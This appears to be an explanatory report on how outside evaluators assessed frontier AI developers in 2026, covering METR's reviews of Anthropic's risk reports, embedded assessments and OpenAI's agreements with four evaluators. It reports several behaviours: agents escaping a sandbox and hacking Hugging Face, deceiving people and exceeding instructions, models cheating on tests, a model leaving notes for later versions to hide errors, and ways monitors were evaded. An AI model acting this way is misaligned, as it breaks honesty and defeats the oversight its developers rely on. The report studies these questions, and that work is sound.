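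### What the best-practice document leaves out

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for organisations that are new to testing. *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which a computer marks the answers, and assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests.

Within those limits, the paper gives practical advice. It recommends that evaluators try out prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another, so that they don't accidentally tailor the method to the final test. With 200 questions, they might use 5 to explore how the model behaves, 145 to adjust the settings and 50 for the final score. An institute that can't afford many questions would lose precision by splitting them, since a score of 50% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points. The Network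 doesn't say what evaluators with little money should prioritise.

The document does not explain how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. It also leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, human uplift studies, expert assessments, and tests of what a model tends to do. These made up much of evaluators' work on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other guidance fills these gaps unevenly. For agents, the Network refers readers to NIST's guidelines, an example protocol from METR and two research papers. The third joint exercise adds advice, such as checking that every task is solvable and trying out settings on a few tasks before the full run. For uplift studies, the Network recommends RAND's suggestions.

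The Network's document names no guidance on building tests, interpreting them or testing safeguards. UK AISI's account of its first year helps with the first two. It suggests comparing models with human experts or novices, depending on who might misuse them, and working out in advance how a measured ability could lead to harm. UK AISI offered these ideas to start a conversation, not as firm recommendations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also covers interpretation, but only for chemical and biological tests. The Network may have left out interpretation because its members have not agreed on whether evaluations need a theory of harm.

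The lack of advice on safeguards is harder to explain, since the Network's second exercise tested them in ten languages. A new institute could reuse the exercise's public prompts, but it would have to work out for itself how to look for new jailbreaks.

### Who runs the models

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises:

| Member | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
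|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 |
| US | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

Countries specialise partly by stage of work. Singapore and the UK design and run the tests, while several others translate them and mark the answers. Some of this division is efficient. Canada had Farsi speakers and Singapore had a working test platform, so Canada had little reason to build another.

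In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought local risks into the test, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the rules for marking them. Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya gained a say in the content but not the means to repeat the test or continue it alone. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice this had little control over the judges.

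Adan and colleagues relied on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's, and they can't tell whether Kenya wanted a larger role. National income does not fully explain the pattern, because Canada is rich and also has no record of running models. But Canada could presumably pay for its own tests. Kenya's institute has permanent staff and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record.

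Computing need not be expensive. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects, and found that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used only about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips for a study of speech recognition. Sunbird had a grant, so it could choose its own methods and publish freely. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, tested models in six African languages using free credits that OpenAI could have withdrawn. A modest, lasting budget for computing would let more institutes test open-weight models in their own languages.

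It would not give them access to a closed model before release. At the 2026 AI Impact Summit in India, several companies pledged to improve their evaluations across languages and local contexts, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. Better tests by developers would help people who use those languages but would not give any institute the means to check the results.

In the meantime, an institute that already has early access, such as UK AISI or CAISI, could run Kenya's fraud tasks on an unreleased model, as Singapore did on released ones. Kenya could then learn how the model handles Kiswahili before Kenyans start using it. The developer would have to let the institute share the results, and Kenya would need a say in how the tasks were scored.

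## Outside review of company evidence and internal systems, March to August 2026

Even evaluators with early access usually test a model over the internet shortly before its release. They learn how the model responds to their prompts, but not what the developer's own copies of it are doing. Developers use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and help train other models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, notes that these internal agents may have fewer restrictions than the public version and may have access to the developer's software, computing power and model weights.

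If an agent tries to sabotage safety research, the harm depends on what the agent has permission to change, whether monitoring software covers it, and how soon somebody reads the alert. An outsider could send the same model thousands of prompts without learning any of this. The developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but outsiders would find it hard to verify that the copy was accurate, and the real systems change constantly.

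In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of one category of traffic, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the software that reads its models' reasoning was not running on those cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

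### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Before METR began examining companies in this way, it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. Some people took this to mean that it was auditing the developers. METR replied that it had not audited either model and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements. It had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would inform a release. OpenAI had not let METR train GPT-4 further or try the final version, which was better at solving problems than the versions METR tested.

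Until October 2025, every assessment on METR's list of its work was a test of particular models. That month, METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" sabotage risk. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts. It had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and its methods would not have worked if a developer had tried to game the review.

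Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It considered eight ways in which the model could prepare the ground for a catastrophe, including doing poor work on safety research, corrupting the training data of later models and running on the company's computers without permission. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It is less satisfied with some of Anthropic's reasoning, which rests on four general claims:

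| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's view |
|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Agrees |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agrees |
| The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Agrees, but finds significant problems in the reasoning |

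METR's uncertainty matters because finding no evidence of dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them. METR expected the model to recognise that many of Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. In its own time-horizon tests, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models the same way.

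Anthropic's evidence on the model's abilities was also thin. It came mainly from a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after a follow-up that METR thought might have pressured them.

METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers cannot have such evidence from public use before a model is released, or at all if the company keeps the model for internal use.

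METR had much more information than readers of the public report. It saw the five withheld passages and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Some answers resolved its concerns. For example, Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan for harmful incentives had failed on 4% of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Anthropic had looked over the unscanned ones by hand, which METR found fairly reassuring. Anthropic also said that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of hidden sabotage than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had unnoticed flaws.

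Anthropic also revised its report in response to the review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which objections Anthropic answered.

METR was still judging Anthropic's case from documents and correspondence. It recommended that somebody test Anthropic's monitoring and other review processes by attacking them, which the review had not done. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. In practice, it asked for one minor point to be less revealing, but METR wants future agreements to limit this power to removing sensitive information.

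These reviews go out of date as quickly as other evaluations. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed Anthropic's argument about models that automate AI research. METR objected that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. The review covers Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

### The Frontier Risk Report

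METR published its Frontier Risk Report later that month. The report gives METR's own assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally in February and March 2026, rather than a review of one company's argument about one model. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them.

The main question was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR divided this question into three parts: what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether safeguards would stop them.

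METR tested capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. To study behaviour, METR collected incidents from system cards, the companies' private reports and its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish the work or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

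METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Some of the evidence on safeguards came from the companies' own statements. METR expected monitoring of the models' reasoning to work partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. Such training might make the reasoning look honest without showing what the model was doing. But a company can also distort a model's reasoning by accident, and a sincere statement about its intentions would not reveal this. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has reported an error that made rewards depend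 partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes.

The public report also does not let readers rank the companies. Buck Shlegeris says it is deliberately very hard to use for comparisons and leaves some facts unattributed. Readers therefore learn that monitoring varied in quality but may not learn which company's was weakest. Shlegeris thinks companies may share more if the result will not embarrass them beside a competitor.

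METR's approach makes it possible to repeat the assessment at regular intervals, whether or not a company is about to release a model. METR considers this much more promising for risks from misaligned models than assessing each model at its public release.

### Three weeks inside Anthropic

METR had stronger evidence about monitoring at Anthropic than at the other three companies. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR made no comparable visit to the other companies, which described their monitoring in answers to a detailed questionnaire.

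The employee played the role of a misbehaving AI model and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR said one of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with access only to the model would have had little chance of finding it.

But a human attacker can think privately, whereas monitors can read a model's reasoning. METR believed that Anthropic's monitors would have caught METR's employee almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes and brainstorming, so it expected current models to find the same attacks very hard. That conclusion depends on models continuing to reason in a form that monitors can read.

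One person could cover only part of the system in three weeks. METR did not report any test of whether alerts reached the right people in time. Anthropic has acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring. A follow-up to the visit was only tentatively planned, so there was no settled arrangement for checking whether Anthropic's fixes worked or later changes created new problems.

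### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and how OpenAI's terms limited the work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood took part under a contract with METR.

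Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering which models took part in the attack, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

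OpenAI first invited the team for two days at the end of July and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. These were a poor basis for judging how agents behaved in general, because agents that did nothing suspicious were less likely to appear. After the team questioned the data, OpenAI invited it back twice in August and supplied many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check meant the team no longer had to take OpenAI's word that the data was nearly complete.

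The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR says a thorough investigation needs. The team at OpenAI had only some of it:

| Needed for a thorough investigation | Available at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model mainly responsible |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
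| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team also could not retrieve data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request it.

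OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower window starting on 7 July, the date from which nearly all the transcripts came. Both windows exclude similar behaviour in training since May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The team was not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent another incident, though someone deciding whether OpenAI had become safer would need those judgements.

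Three people could not read all the transcripts, since many contained millions of tokens (short pieces of text that models process). They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident. Using it to analyse the evidence was probably unavoidable at that scale and speed, but an unrelated model would have given a more independent second opinion. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

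OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. Wijk and colleagues say that no unexplained redaction was important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that they considered whether a critical report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some editing and redaction decisions.

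A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. OpenAI provided more data than the original two-day plan suggested, but it still decided which questions the investigators could answer.

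### A proposal for permanent access

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues propose how this should work, and say that it should cover at least three areas:

- Monitoring: whether it covers the agents that could do most damage, whether it catches them, and whether anyone acts on the alerts in time.
- Security controls and permissions: whether agents can get out of their restricted environments or obtain access that their tasks don't require.
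- Alignment: whether training encourages bad behaviour, how models behave in use, and whether current methods will still work on more capable models.

Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request for more access. At OpenAI, by contrast, the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the start.

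The paper recommends a continuous presence because internal systems change so quickly. Other industries already have this. For example, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. Continuous access would let evaluators check whether a fix had worked and start investigating an incident without first negotiating a contract. But they might become too close to the people they assess, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that co-workers based elsewhere periodically review the evaluators' findings.

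Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether the omissions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and the company would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted. In time, evaluators could take the worst unresolved cases to a government body. Neither of the 2026 visits tested an arrangement like this.

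### Secrets, lawsuits and staff time

Outside evaluators who work in a company's offices may overhear plans or learn techniques that would help a competitor. The company can reduce this risk by issuing its own laptops, restricting permissions, using separate rooms and checking what evaluators take away. It can also require them to wait before joining a rival. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that with strict enough rules, evaluators could be less of a risk than employees, who may be able to move directly to a competitor. But a waiting period could make evaluators harder to recruit, since it would rule out some of their most obvious next jobs.

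Legal exposure is harder to remove. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise demand an embedded evaluator's notes. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid creating evidence that could be used against it by refusing to take part. The paper suggests that contracts could even let companies withdraw before publication. This might persuade more of them to take part, but, much as with Anthropic's veto, a company could keep the most important reports from the public.

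Staff time is probably the easiest burden of outside review to justify. OpenAI's researchers had to answer questions and collect data during an unusually busy period, but OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If outside checks prevented even one such incident, they could save far more time than they took. The two visits do not show that outside checks would have prevented this one, because METR's March visit was to a different company. Still, an evaluator checking which of OpenAI's agents had no monitoring would have had a good chance of finding the gap.

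### Which questions become answerable

Inside access would let evaluators work on several questions that nobody outside a company can answer from a finished model.

| Question | What evaluators need | Outside work in the two 2026 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Does monitoring catch misbehaving agents? | The live monitoring systems | METR tested some of Anthropic's |
| Do alerts reach someone in time? | Alert queues and incident records | None reported |
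| Can agents obtain access they shouldn't have? | Their restricted environments and permission records | No systematic test |
| Does training reward deception or cheating? | Training tasks and checkpoints | None |
| Will current alignment methods work on stronger models? | Experiments, computing power and senior expertise | None |

Tests of a released model can miss changes that happened during training. In one part of OpenAI o3's training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. If later training taught a model to stop mentioning this, evaluators who saw only the final version could not tell that it had ever done so.

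Inside access could also help answer the questions about energy and labour that more grants cannot answer. But the three minimum areas do not include those subjects, so evaluators would need a wider agreement to examine them.

Access alone is not enough to evaluate stronger models. Anthropic studied a version of Claude, which it called "Hacker-Opus", that had learned to pursue rewards. The model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment. Anthropic had full access to the model and still lacked a reliable test, so an outside evaluator would need to develop a better one. That requires expertise comparable to that of a developer's senior alignment researchers.

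Reviewing five companies in a quarter would take more than five people working full time. METR's employee examined most of two topics, the coverage and accuracy of monitoring, in three weeks. Charnock and colleagues list eight topics across their three areas, so at the same rate one person would need 12 weeks, almost a full quarter, to cover them all at one company. The real figure would be higher because METR examined only some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, and alignment research is likely to take much longer.

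Those people would also need different skills, which is partly why Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do all of this work. METR organised both embedded assessments in 2026 and had already fallen behind on measuring the time horizons of new models. If it provided permanent staff for several developers without hiring more researchers, it would have to do fewer of these measurements.

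## How OpenAI divided work among four evaluators in November 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators stay longer and see more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that each frontier company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared this to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He said that Anthropic was committing to the proposal unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

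Six days later, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed an open letter about what such promises should include, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls on developers to use evaluators that they do not own, govern or do other significant business with, and to give those evaluators full editorial control. It also calls on each developer to host several organisations that cover different risks, and to let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

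OpenAI published its plans for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four priority areas and seven principles, which rely on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested with evidence, and it should be presented with its assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. For example, a company might claim that its monitors catch nearly every attempt by an agent to copy model weights, and use that claim in a safety case for letting agents work on its internal code.

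OpenAI's first priority was for outsiders to judge its safety cases, from training to public release. It expected several assessors to divide this work according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence held up, whether staff had kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception or getting round restrictions. OpenAI also wanted outsiders to test its safeguards against jailbreaks and misuse in cyber and biology, and to examine, under realistic conditions, how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

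### The four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The phase focuses on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. Depending on the task, assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to some of the staff responsible.

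| Evaluator | Task | Staff and duration | Access | Main audience | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, flagged behaviour, approved staff | OpenAI and the public | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and tests, monitoring records | OpenAI and the public | Reports to come |
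| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts, safety-case documents | The public; a board committee gets the full version | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers working at OpenAI | Internal models and systems during training runs | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |

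This is much more staff time than earlier visits involved. Apollo's team alone will spend roughly 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with the three that METR's employee spent attacking Anthropic's monitoring in March. The evaluators also start much earlier in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

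### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is looking for subversion, meaning a model undermining the alignment or control of itself or its successors. OpenAI has already published one worrying example, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

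Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Rigorous tests and red teaming do not provoke such behaviour.
3. No model has tried to subvert control while working inside OpenAI.
4. If a model did plan subversion, it would be possible to detect its reasoning.

To check the first claim, Apollo can examine the code, the datasets and the results of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Where the model's written reasoning survives, Apollo can compare it with the reward. If attempts in which the model hid a mistake scored higher than attempts in which it admitted one, that would be evidence against the claim. Apollo can also question checkpoints from the middle of training.

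The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. OpenAI's records might contain no attempted subversion because no model tried it, or because the monitors could not recognise the reasoning behind it. Apollo would have to show that the monitors were likely to notice an attempt before it could treat the lack of recorded attempts as reassuring. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the other three subjects.

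Apollo has worked with OpenAI on some of these problems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint research in which, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured their grader's preferences over users' instructions. That experience should save the team time, but it also means that Apollo will partly be assessing training methods it has helped OpenAI to study.

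### METR's two assessments

METR's first task is to find misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities for studying it, within the agreed access. METR can search the records and then do experiments that try to provoke a behaviour.

That freedom to follow up leads matters because reading transcripts at random would miss rare problems. If METR read 3,000 random transcripts and found nothing wrong, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000, assuming it could recognise the behaviour. A run of 10 million attempts could still contain up to 10,000 bad ones. Targeted searches and experiments can find cases that a random sample would miss, but they are less useful for estimating how common those cases are.

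The second task, attacking OpenAI's monitoring, would follow an earlier exercise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the monitoring system, separately from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. A second exercise would let METR check the fixes and look for weaknesses in anything OpenAI has added since. OpenAI has so far agreed to this exercise only provisionally.

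### Transluce and Goodfire

Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests as well as its models. A good result on an alignment evaluation may only mean that the test is weak, as Anthropic found with Hacker-Opus. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will review how well OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The staff can read raw chains of thought and use some of their own tools and tests on the same models, so they can look for behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed.

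Six weeks is a short time for this work. Transluce sees selected evaluations, so it can judge those but may not be able to judge the whole collection. It describes the pilot as a first step. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to follow it in early 2027 with a more complete assessment based on wider access, but they have not settled the details.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Its researchers will use its software to monitor training runs and help find the causes of unwanted behaviour. This could catch problems that never show up in a model's answers or written reasoning. But OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion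 and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible buyer. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much information about their safety.

### Overlaps and gaps

| Question | Evaluators assigned to it |
|---|---|
| Did training encourage bad behaviour? | Apollo, METR and Goodfire |
| Do alignment tests bring bad behaviour out? | Apollo and Transluce |
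| Would monitors detect it? | Apollo, and METR if the second assessment goes ahead |
| Has it happened during internal use? | Apollo |
| Can agents get past sandboxes and access controls? | None directly |
| Can people misuse the models for cyber or biological attacks? | None |
| How much is AI speeding up OpenAI's own research? | None |
| What are the social and environmental effects? | None |

The overlaps are mostly useful. Apollo looks for one kind of behaviour in training, while METR looks for misalignment more generally, so each could notice something the other would not look for. They can check each other's findings if they study the same model. Studying different models would cover more of OpenAI's work but make it hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from the models or the methods. Apollo could also use Transluce's results. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests often miss deception,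 Apollo would have to give less weight to good scores on those tests when judging its second claim.

The gaps in coverage of cyber and biological misuse are the easiest to justify. OpenAI named both as priorities in September, but specialist evaluators already test models for them before release, as SecureBio, Irregular and UK AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and can do most of that work without an office at OpenAI.

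The omission of sandboxes and access controls is more serious, because only someone inside the company can test the real ones, and the Hugging Face attack began with an escape from a sandbox. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists three minimum areas, and this is the only one that the November phase assigns to nobody. METR might find such flaws while testing the monitors, but nobody has the job of looking for them systematically. In the summer exercise, METR and Redwood found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and act with a user's full permissions.

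None of the four evaluators examines energy use or data labour either. The developers made their September pledges after AI agents went rogue over the summer, and the assignments reflect those incidents.

### How the terms compare with an employee's access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Most of the difference comes from who can decide what to look at next. An employee who noticed something odd in a training run could usually read the code, search old messages and ask whoever set it up. The evaluators can do some of this, but only within limits OpenAI sets.

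Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data is unfavourable. Transluce can make further requests during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant them. Transluce will publish a record of its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

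OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). This rule may prevent accidental leaks, but an employee who thinks managers are ignoring a safety problem will probably not want them to know about the conversation.

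Even when a conversation with an employee is approved, Apollo cannot publish what the employee says unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI issues a formal attestation confirming it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody read the monitoring alerts for a weekend. If Apollo can see the alert records, it can check the claim and publish the finding. If it can't, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over what Apollo can publish about events that left no written record.

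OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer monitoring exercise, under which METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions.

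Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public report will therefore cover only released models, even though Transluce will have access to at least one internal model. An internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so the report will omit the kind of model that prompted the programme. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

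The same committee is the last resort in a dispute. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact there, then to executives and the committee, though it can also go to the committee directly. Transluce says the committee oversees safety for the board and is independent of the executives, but the committee is still part of the OpenAI organisation. The procedure has no step for referring a dispute to a regulator or an outside arbitrator.

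### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Old messages could show when people first noticed a problem and what they decided to do, which is hard to reconstruct from training data.

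OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said these assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

There was no agreed standard, but OpenAI had several proposals to work from. The open letter and the paper on embedded assessments had appeared in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 September, and METR published proposals for assessing alignment and monitoring in October. METR wanted evaluators to have roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same question would have. In METR's case at least, OpenAI knew what fuller access would involve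 and offered less. As Mother Jones points out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, also criticises the company for setting different terms for each assessor. Some variation makes sense, since an interpretability researcher and someone reviewing test designs need different things. But different terms make the results harder to compare, and a developer that negotiates separately with four small organisations is in a stronger position than one that must offer them all the same terms.

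Zvi is pleased that the pilot programme exists. He considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he says the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between developers and the US government, and did not mention Altman's commitment. Zvi takes this as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from that stronger commitment, though he hopes the pilot will prove to be a step towards it.

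### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic says it is keeping its pledge. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. SecureBio gives Anthropic's programme a biology specialist, which OpenAI's first phase lacks. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

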